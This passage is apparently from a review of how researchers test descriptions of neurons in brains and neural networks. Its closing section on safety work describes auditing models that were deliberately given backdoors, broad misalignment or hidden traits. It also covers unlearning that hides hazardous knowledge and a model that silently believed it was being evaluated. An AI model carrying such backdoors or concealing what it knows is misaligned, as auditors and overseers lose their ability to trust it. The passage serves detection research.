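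Selectivity may also matter more at some stages of training than at others. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) tracked class selectivity in a larger network, ResNet-50, as it learned ImageNet. It rose sharply during the first pass through the training images. It then fell over the next three to five passes in the early and middle parts of the network, but stayed high in the last part.

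In two of the three early and middle parts of the network, removing the most selective units did more damage during this early period of training than later, but still less than removing random units. Throughout training, removing selective units from the last part of the network did more damage than removing random ones.

Suppressing selectivity from the start of training made the finished network less accurate, but suppressing it from the fifth pass onwards made little difference. The first result conflicts with the improvement in ResNet18, where the penalty also applied throughout training. The different networks and datasets may explain the conflict, but nobody has shown that they do.

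Ranadive and colleagues suggest that early layers first learn crude shortcuts for identifying the right class, which later layers use until they have learned something better. On this account, many selective units in the middle of a trained network are left over from early training. A researcher could find a clear best stimulus for such a unit and attribute to it a function it no longer has.

### Stimulating motion and face areas

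Researchers can test the causal role of a group of neurons in a brain by passing a small current through an electrode. *Cortical microstimulation influences perceptual judgements of motion direction* (Salzman, Britten and Newsome, 1990) used this method in the middle temporal area (MT), which contains clusters of neurons that prefer the same direction of motion. Monkeys watched a field of moving dots and looked towards one of two targets to report the overall direction, receiving a drink if they were right (*Playing the electric light orchestra*). When the researchers stimulated a cluster during the display, the monkeys chose its preferred direction more often.

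Newsome, Britten and colleagues (1990) combined this stimulation result with two other findings. Chemical damage to MT made monkeys worse at judging motion, and MT neurons were sensitive enough to the dots' motion to account for how well healthy monkeys judged it. The recordings, the damage and the stimulation all support the role in judging motion that the neurons' preferred stimulus suggests.

In *Microstimulation of inferotemporal cortex influences face categorization*, Afraz, Kiani and Esteky (2006) ran a similar test with faces. Two monkeys saw a noisy picture for 54 milliseconds and reported with an eye movement whether it showed a face. The researchers stimulated 31 face-selective sites and 55 others for 50 milliseconds at a time. They called a site face-selective if its average response to faces exceeded its average response to other images by more than one standard deviation.

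Stimulation made the monkeys report faces significantly more often at 19 of the 31 face-selective sites and at only one other site, which had narrowly missed the cut-off for face selectivity. No site produced a significant shift away from reporting faces. The shift toward reporting faces was larger at more selective sites, with a correlation of 0.64 when the current came 50 to 100 milliseconds after the picture appeared. There was no significant correlation when the current came in the first 50 milliseconds, before visual signals normally reach the area. The monkeys also lost more juice as the shift grew, so they weren't choosing "face" to earn more.

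Selectivity predicted the effect of a site much better in this experiment than in the networks of Morcos and colleagues. This is probably partly because the monkeys' task was about the same category as the selectivity measure, which makes the experiment more like Zhou's tests of single classes than a test of overall accuracy. Redundancy also can't hide the effect of stimulation the way it can hide the effect of ablation. However, the evidence is about groups of cells, since a current excites many neighbouring neurons at once, and the shifts were larger where the neighbouring sites also preferred faces.

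Silencing gives a similar result. *A causal relationship between face-patch activity and face-detection behavior* reports that monkeys became worse at detecting faces after researchers inactivated one face area on one side of the brain. For comparison, the researchers also used injections that missed the area.

Neither experiment shows that these areas serve only face perception. *The effect of face patch microstimulation on perception of faces and objects* reports that stimulating face areas in macaques strongly distorted how the animals perceived faces, but also affected how they perceived apples and cartoon houses. Some of the affected objects had not activated the stimulated area, so a search for its best stimulus would not have found them.

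### An area that follows decisions without being needed for them

Neurons can also be closely related to a decision without being necessary for it. *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream* (Katz, Yates and colleagues, 2016) compared MT with the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) while two monkeys judged the direction of motion. LIP neurons gradually increased or decreased their firing as the monkey watched, and their firing changed faster when the motion was stronger, as if they were adding up the evidence.

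The researchers used choice probability to measure how well each neuron's activity predicted the monkey's choice. For two trials with the same motion but different choices, it is the chance that the neuron fired more on the trial that ended in its preferred choice. A value of 0.5 means the neuron's activity and the choice were unrelated. They then silenced each area with muscimol, a drug that inhibits neurons.

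| Area | Average choice probability | Sessions with the drug | Loss of sensitivity to motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT | 0.54 | 6 | 68.5% |
| LIP | 0.70 | 21 | 3.7%, not significant |

Silencing LIP, the area whose activity better predicted the monkeys' choices, had no measurable effect on them. Electrodes showed that the drug had silenced the neurons, and in a separate task it made the monkeys choose targets on the affected side less often. Katz and colleagues suggest that LIP's activity may reflect signals sent back from areas that make the decision.

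Another possibility is that other areas compensated for the loss. Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, silenced about 1.5 times as much tissue in four monkeys and tracked their choices trial by trial. In the first 100 trials, all four chose the target on the affected side less often. This bias faded and had almost disappeared by trial 500, although the neurons were still silent. In the three monkeys given muscimol, the bias also weakened across sessions. Averaging over a long session could therefore hide a real effect.

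Katz and colleagues had looked for such a recovery and found none. Jeurissen and colleagues suspect that the earlier experiment silenced too few of the relevant neurons, leaving others nearby to compensate quickly. They also argue that its highly visible motion may have given the monkeys less reason to add up evidence over time. But Katz and colleagues had also tried the moving dots used in older experiments, and silencing LIP still made no difference.

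The newer results make it hard to say that LIP has no influence on these decisions. They are weaker evidence that LIP adds up information about motion, because the main effect was a bias against one side, like the one Katz and colleagues saw when monkeys chose freely between targets, and changes in sensitivity to the stimulus were inconsistent between animals.

*A neural mechanism for terminating decisions* found a more specific effect in the superior colliculus, a midbrain area with connections to and from LIP. Silencing the colliculus delayed the monkeys' decisions, especially when the motion was weak. At the weakest motion, the delay was about five times as long as in a simple eye-movement task, so slower eye movements couldn't explain it. This suggests that the monkeys needed more evidence before they committed to a choice.

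### Circuits of neurons in a language model

In a language model, researchers can look for the whole group of neurons that produces a behaviour and test them together. Arora and colleagues did this for subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, "does" should score higher than "do". The team measured m, the model's score for the correct verb minus its score for the incorrect one.

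To rank the neurons, they multiplied the change in each neuron's activation between the singular and plural versions of a sentence by an estimate of how strongly that neuron affects m. They then kept the highest-ranked neurons as the circuit, held all the others at their average activations, and computed

faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_none) / (m_model − m_none)

Here m_circuit is the result with only the circuit working normally, m_model is the result for the whole model, and m_none is the result with every neuron held at its average. A perfect circuit scores 1. They also held only the circuit's neurons at their averages and left the rest alone. The same formula then gives a measure they call completeness, which is ideally 0.

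Suppose m is 4 for the whole model, 0 with every neuron held at its average, and 3.8 with only the circuit working. Faithfulness is then 3.8/4 = 0.95. If m is 0.2 with only the circuit disabled, completeness is 0.2/4 = 0.05.

The second measure, completeness, detects redundancy. In the network y = min(1, a + b), with zero as the replacement value, a alone produces the right output for a dog, so it has a perfect faithfulness of 1. But disabling a leaves the output unchanged, so its completeness is also 1, the worst value. Only a circuit that includes both units scores well on both measures. An ordinary gradient would miss both units, because a small change in either has no effect while the output is at its cap.

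About 200 neurons achieved nearly perfect values on both measures, averaged over four kinds of sentence. Arora and colleagues ranked the neurons on 300 pairs of sentences and tested the circuits on 40 new pairs for each kind.

The researchers also traced how a chat version of the model answers questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Their method found 257 influential neurons, and they picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The researchers then steered each group by multiplying its activations by a chosen number while the model ran.

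Steering five of the groups changed the model's top answer in a way that fitted their labels. When the researchers suppressed the "Texas" group, for example, the model still named a state capital, but not Austin. Only the "state" group left the top answer unchanged when steered. Other neurons may have compensated for it, or steering it may have changed the probabilities too little to affect the top answer. The neurons' descriptions alone would not have revealed this difference between the "state" group and the other five.

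A single neuron could also have a large effect. The most influential one in the "say a capital" group was described as "the phrase 'is' when referring to state capitals". Steering that neuron could change the top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 questions of this type. This is stronger evidence for its role than the description, since many neurons might respond to the same phrase without affecting the answer.

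The choice of 23 neurons makes the circuit look simpler than it is. The researchers selected these neurons partly because their descriptions made sense, and they acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### States the system never visits

Ablation replaces a unit's activation with another value, and the choice of value affects the result. In their CIFAR-10 networks, Morcos and colleagues found that setting units to zero did significantly less damage than setting them to their average. Zero can be more typical of a unit than its average. If a unit has an activation of 10 for 1% of images and 0 for the rest, its normal value is 0, while its average is 0.1, a value it never takes. Unit c is always at 1, so its normal value is its average, not zero.

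Replacing activations with their averages can also create combinations that never otherwise occur. Suppose one unit is on for daytime scenes and another for night-time scenes, and the two kinds of scene are equally common. Holding both units at their averages of 0.5 represents the scene as half day and half night. Any mistakes the network then makes may come from this combination rather than from the missing information. Copying both activations from another photograph would avoid this contradiction, though the copied values could still clash with the rest of the network's activity.

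Steering can push a model even further from its usual states. In the Texas experiment, the researchers could multiply activations by anything from −4 to 4. A negative multiplier reverses a neuron's contribution rather than just removing it, and the neuron might never contribute that way in ordinary text.

Experiments on brains have similar problems. Silencing one area can disturb others that depend on its signals, an effect neurologists call diaschisis. Jeurissen and colleagues point out that a deficit therefore doesn't prove that the silenced area normally performs the task. The effects of electrical stimulation can spread too, since a current can excite both areas that send fibres to the site and areas that receive fibres from it. In the face experiment, Afraz and colleagues delivered 200 pulses per second to a whole cluster of cells, which may have caused activity unlike any that a real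 face produces. The shift in the monkeys' answers shows that activity in the cluster can influence what they report, but it doesn't measure how much the cluster contributes when a monkey looks at a face without stimulation.

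## Testing a description of a unit

Arora and colleagues could test the label "Texas" because it implied that suppressing those neurons would stop the model from answering "Austin". An optimised image gives no testable prediction until someone describes in words what it shows. For example, "this unit responds to dogs" implies that new photographs of dogs will activate the unit and that other photographs won't, which could turn out to be false.

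According to *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025), a description of a unit should approximate, in terms a person can understand, the function that turns inputs into the unit's activation. A good description therefore covers the inputs that leave the unit inactive as well as those that excite it.

### Predicting responses to new inputs

The simplest test is to check the description against inputs that weren't used to write it. Suppose a researcher has labelled a unit "dogs", but it responds only to huskies and wolves. A new collection of 1,000 photographs includes 5 wolves and 100 dogs, 20 of which are huskies.

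| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How many of the dogs activate the unit? | 20 of 100 |
| How many of the activating photographs show dogs? | 20 of 25 |
| For how many photographs is the label's prediction right? | 915 of 1,000 |

The answer to the first question shows that the label is too broad, and the answer to the second shows that it misses some of what the unit responds to. Neither fault is apparent from the overall accuracy of 91.5%. A label that predicted no response to anything would be more accurate, at 97.5%, because the unit rarely responds.

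Researchers can avoid this by testing equal numbers of activating and non-activating inputs, but the score can then overstate how well the description would work in ordinary use. Suppose a program given a neuron's description correctly classifies 95% of activating passages and 95% of the others, and the neuron activates in 1% of all text. Among 10,000 passages, the program picks out 95 of the 100 that activate the neuron, plus 495 that don't, so only 16% of its picks are right. A figure like the 95% that Tigges and colleagues reported against random text is hard to interpret without knowing how often the neuron activates.

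### Descriptions written by language models

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, automated both the writing and the testing. They had GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, describe every neuron in the older and much smaller GPT-2:

1. GPT-4 reads passages marked with the neuron's activation at each token and writes a short explanation.
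2. Given only the explanation and some passages, GPT-4 estimates the activation at each token.
3. The score measures how well these estimates correlate with the real activations.

If the real activations at four tokens are 0, 0, 8 and 2, estimates of 0, 0, 10 and 0 have a correlation of 0.97 with them. Estimates of 0, 0, 4 and 1 are half the true size but have a correlation of 1, because correlation does not depend on scale.

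The vast majority of the explanations scored poorly, and GPT-4 wrote worse ones than people did. The 1.7% figure for interpretable neurons comes from this project. A low score doesn't prove that a neuron has no simple description, because GPT-4 may have missed the description in step 1 or applied a good one badly in step 2. Bills and colleagues raised the scores by having GPT-4 generate possible counterexamples and revise its explanation based on the neuron's responses to them. Using a more capable model to write the explanations also helped, as did training the model under study with a different activation function.

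Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested these explanations more strictly in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023). They checked whether a neuron activates on all the texts that refer to the concept in its explanation, and only on those. Even the explanations GPT-4 was most confident in had high error rates.

Later methods made descriptions cheaper and better. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained a model with 8 billion parameters to write descriptions, and released one description for every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B. On automated measures, the descriptions were similar in quality to a human expert's. The description of the "John" neuron that didn't mention John came from this set.

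The survey in *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) shows that descriptions of vision units have mostly come from the inputs that activate a unit most. One method instead divides the unit's activation range into five bands and describes each separately. Another exception, MAIA, is an agent that can generate or edit images while it works out a description. It can test whether a unit that seems to detect birds still responds after the bird is removed, much as Lettvin's team did with the fly and the photograph.

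An automated score can also be high for reasons unrelated to the description. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) examines structural shortcuts in the evaluation data. For example, if all the activating passages came from websites and all the others from novels, a scoring model could separate them whatever the description was. A researcher can check for this by giving the scoring model another neuron's description. If the score barely falls, the original score depended little on the description.

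### From photographs to words and back to images

A harder test is to generate new inputs from the description alone. These inputs can reflect only what the words convey, so they mostly lack the incidental details of the original photographs.

Vedang Lad and colleagues did this for macaque neurons in *Letting the neural code speak*, using digital twins of 438 neurons in V1 and 205 in V4. Their procedure for each neuron was:

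1. Run 1.2 million ImageNet photographs through the twin and select the 15 with the highest predicted responses. For neurons with enough baseline activity to show suppression, also select the 15 with the lowest.
2. Have Gemini 3.0 Pro, a Google model, write a detailed caption for each photograph.
3. Have Gemini read the captions and describe what excites the neuron and what suppresses it.
4. Turn each description into several prompts, and have an image generator, Imagen 4.0, make new images from them.
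5. Rotate, resize and shift each new image to find the version with the most extreme predicted response.
6. Compare that response with the twin's responses to the photographs.

They used captions because current models are bad at comparing many pictures at once, especially when the pictures share only a property such as orientation. To check that the captions kept enough detail, they had Imagen redraw photographs from the captions alone. The redrawn images resembled their originals much more than they resembled unrelated photographs. Step 5 was necessary because the descriptions captured what a neuron responded to better than they captured the position or angle at which it had to appear.

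One V4 neuron's description centred on an eye-like feature with strong contrast. The new images showed round, glossy forms with bright highlights, and the twin predicted strong responses to them. However, the images didn't fully reflect the neuron's tolerance for different background colours.

The table shows the share of neurons for which the best new image passed a given threshold. As a control, the researchers rotated, resized and shifted random photographs in the same way.

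| Area and effect | Threshold among natural photographs | New images | Random photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4, excitation | Above 95th percentile | 96.1% | 8.8% |
| V4, excitation | Above 99th percentile | 84.4% | 0.0% |
| V4, suppression | Below 5th percentile | 97.6% | 13.3% |
| V1, excitation | Above 95th percentile | 96.1% | 8.1% |
| V1, suppression | Below 5th percentile | 56.6% | 23.5% |
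| V1, suppression | Below 1st percentile | 47.8% | 4.0% |

The control is essential because adjusting a picture's position and keeping the best version raises the response to almost any picture. The large gap between the last two columns must come mainly from the descriptions.

The 95th percentile is still a modest threshold. About 60,000 of the 1.2 million photographs exceed it, whereas the description came from the top 15. Lad and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest comparing the new images directly with those 15 photographs.

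Suppression in V1 was the clear exception. When the threshold moved from the 10th percentile to the 1st, the success rate of the descriptions fell only from 59.5% to 47.8%, while the rate for random photographs fell from 43.8% to 4.0%. So the descriptions worked well for about half of these neurons and failed even the easiest test for about 40%.

Lad and colleagues suggest that too many different patterns may suppress a V1 neuron for one description to cover, or that language and image generators may handle exact angles and stripe widths badly. Neither explanation is fully convincing. Karantzas and colleagues found that the least exciting photographs for most V1 neurons resembled one another, which counts against the first. Imprecise drawing should also have spoiled the exciting images, but those worked for 96.1% of V1 neurons.

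The V1 descriptions mentioned oriented edges, stripe widths and contrast, which physiologists already knew mattered there. Lad and colleagues treat this as a check on the method, since it was given no information about V1. But they did ask Gemini about orientation, size and contrast in the instructions, so the check wasn't entirely blind.

Random photographs also can't show whether a description fits its own neuron better than it fits other neurons. Images of "round shapes with strong contrast" might excite a large share of V4 neurons. Recording each neuron's responses to images made from another neuron's description would test this.

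The study has some indirect evidence on this. Lad and colleagues measured how similar the predicted responses of each pair of neurons were, once with the original photographs and once with the new images. The two sets of similarities correlated at 0.49 in V4 and 0.25 in V1. If every neuron had received the same vague description, the correlation would have been close to zero. The descriptions therefore preserved some of what distinguishes one neuron from another but lost much of it, especially in V1.

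### A judge that didn't choose the images

The same digital twin chose the photographs in step 1 and evaluated the new images in step 6. Suppose a neuron responds to curved edges, but its twin has wrongly learned that it responds to eyes. The twin picks 15 photographs of eyes, Gemini describes eyes, Imagen draws eyes, and the twin predicts strong responses to them. The description passes the test even though it is wrong about the neuron. The 96.1% therefore shows that words can capture most twins' preferences, but not yet that they capture the neurons'.

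Judging the images with a separately trained model, as Karantzas and colleagues did, would expose errors peculiar to one twin but not errors that both models share. Lad and colleagues note that the training data of the models they used (Gemini, Imagen and the network behind the V4 twin) overlap heavily with ImageNet, which also supplied the photographs. A feature common in ImageNet is easy for all of these models to recognise, describe, draw and respond to. The random photographs came from ImageNet too but excited far fewer neurons, so the overlap can't explain the whole result. The descriptions might still fail on drawings, scientific images or anything else unlike ImageNet.

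The decisive test would be to show the new images to a monkey while recording from the same neurons. An experimenter could mix them with the 15 original photographs, some random ones and images made from other neurons' descriptions. The recordings would show how strongly each neuron responds to the new images compared with the best photographs, and whether its description is specific to it. The new images will probably evoke a weaker response, since the mouse neurons of Ding and colleagues responded less to the varied images than their digital twins had predicted.

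Even a good result would leave out many neurons. Lad and colleagues excluded the neurons that the twins predicted badly, so their successes in V4 cover about half of the neurons recorded there.

### The dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. Using the standard analysis of the time, they found voxels in the salmon that significantly predicted the emotional situations. They had deliberately not corrected for the number of tests. If an analyst tests 1,000 voxels of pure noise at the usual 5% level, about 50 will look significant. The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each voxel must be significant at the 0.005% level.

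*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability research has a similar problem that is harder to fix. It defines a dead salmon as a full analysis that returns an explanation for a system known to contain no relevant mechanism. Its own example uses a version of BERT with random weights, run on 300 sentences from film reviews. Some patterns in the network's activity correlated with whether a review was positive. A probe, a simple classifier trained on the network's activations, also predicted the sentiment better than chance.

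Correcting for the number of tests would remove the correlations, but not necessarily the probe's success. A random network still turns "wonderful" and "dreadful" into different activations, and the probe can learn to tell them apart. The words already carry the sentiment, so the probe can detect it without the network computing it. The paper lists comparable results for several other methods, including sparse autoencoders, which have found apparently interpretable features in untrained transformers.

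The remedy is to run the same method on randomised versions of the network and report how much better the trained one does. Suppose descriptions predict a trained network's activations with 80% accuracy, and descriptions of untrained networks reach 72%. The gain is 30 points over guessing but only 8 over the untrained networks. If k of B randomised networks do at least as well as the trained one, the probability of such a result by chance is

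p = (k + 1) / (B + 1)

With 20 randomised networks, none of which matches the trained one, p is 1/21, or just under 0.05.

Other controls are narrower. Resetting the weights of one block tests whether the result depends on what that block learned. Randomly rotating a layer's activations tests whether the result is specific to the units or would hold for any set of directions. Several of these controls require no more than one run of the model.

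One objection is that better methods will fix the failures one by one. According to the paper, however, many of the fixes so far have themselves been statistical controls, introduced separately for each method. The paper doesn't propose the full procedure for exploratory work, which is meant to produce ideas rather than test them.

Predicting a unit's activity better than labels do in an untrained network is weak evidence that a description is correct, as the paper acknowledges. If a unit responds to cats and cars, the label "cats" will pass this test easily but still be wrong. A more serious problem, according to the paper, is that incompatible explanations, such as "dogs' eyes" and "dogs' faces", can fit the same evidence equally well. It recommends reporting both until a more targeted test, such as covering the eyes, rules one out. Running more tests of the same kind will give a more precise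 estimate of each explanation's accuracy, but it won't show which is right.

### Predicting the effect of an intervention

A description can also cover how a unit affects the output. *Circuit Insights* (2025) gives a language model three lists for each unit: the tokens that matter most in activating it, the tokens it makes more likely and the tokens it makes less likely. The language model then writes a description of one or two sentences. It is allowed to ignore lists that look incoherent, because the lists often contain unrelated words. This makes the descriptions clearer, but it also lets the model discard evidence that doesn't fit a simple description.

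A description of this kind predicts the result of an intervention. If a neuron adds "John", silencing it should make "John" less likely in the passages where the neuron is active, and should affect other names less. The prediction has to be specific, for example that removing a bed unit will hurt the recognition of bedrooms more than that of waterfalls. If an experiment shows only that silencing a neuron harms the model, it identifies a neuron the model relies on but doesn't test whether the neuron's description is right, as *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) points out.

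Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4's explanations partly by intervention, treating each one as a claim that the concept it names affects the model's output through the neuron it describes. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* reports that even the most confident explanations identified neurons with little or no such effect. This is weaker evidence against the explanations than their errors on new text. Shone and Dunlap found that changing a fact usually takes many neurons, so a correctly described neuron could have little effect by itself.

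### Do descriptions help in safety work?

For some purposes, the test of a set of descriptions is whether a person who has them can do a job better than a person who doesn't. Lindsey explains that safety researchers want tools for looking inside a model because newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down, so reading their output may catch fewer problems.

In the second part of their study, Shone and Dunlap tried using neurons for this work in models with public weights. Either an agent running on Claude or a simple similarity search chose the neurons, based on each neuron's top passages, its automated description and the J-lens, which translates a neuron's contribution into words. The neurons needed no further training or labelled examples.

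**Detecting harmful text.** A neuron that responds to a harmful subject can be used to flag any text that activates it above a chosen level. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A classifier is therefore usually the better choice when good labelled examples are available, but a neuron could be a useful stopgap for a new kind of harm that nobody has labelled yet.

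**Steering.** A researcher can add a neuron's fixed vector, w, directly to the residual stream:

h′ = h + αw

Here h is the model's state at a token and α sets the steering strength. Vectors taken from neurons steered the models' behaviour about as well as trained methods. This result supports the part of a description that concerns a neuron's output, which a detection test can't check.

**Auditing.** An auditor looks for behaviour that a model's developers don't know about. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model (one given extra training) with the same neuron in the original. Researchers had deliberately given the fine-tuned models known flaws. Some had a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave only when a particular trigger appears. Some had been trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour and then behaved badly much more widely. Others had picked up a trait from another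 model's seemingly unrelated output. The neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviour.

Shone and Dunlap also conclude that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons already had. If so, an auditor can still use descriptions written for the original model to examine the altered one. A planted flaw lets researchers check the auditor's answer, but it may be easier to find than one that arises by accident.

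They then examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and examining the neurons helped explain how. The mechanism resembled a backdoor in the methods whose effects generalised. Testing only a model's answers could easily miss the hidden knowledge, because a model can answer wrongly whether it has lost a fact or is blocking it.

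Descriptions for auditing can also cover more than a single unit. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe a model's whole internal state at one token. One copy of the model turns the list of activations into text, and another turns the text back into activations. Training rewards the pair when the reconstructed activations match the originals, so the text has to carry information about them. But training doesn't directly reward true or readable text, and the two copies could in principle come to use words in ways a reader would misunderstand.

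The researchers found that the text became more informative as training went on. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they used the text to find cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't mention this. They checked such findings with other methods. In an automated test, AI agents had to investigate a deliberately misaligned model, and agents that could read the text did better than agents using the comparison methods.

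Descriptions that are often wrong can still help an auditor, who treats each one as a lead. If eight in ten are wrong but each takes only a few minutes to check against the model's behaviour, the other two may save days of searching. An automatic monitor with the same error rate would mostly block harmless text, so its descriptions must first pass much stricter tests on ordinary inputs.
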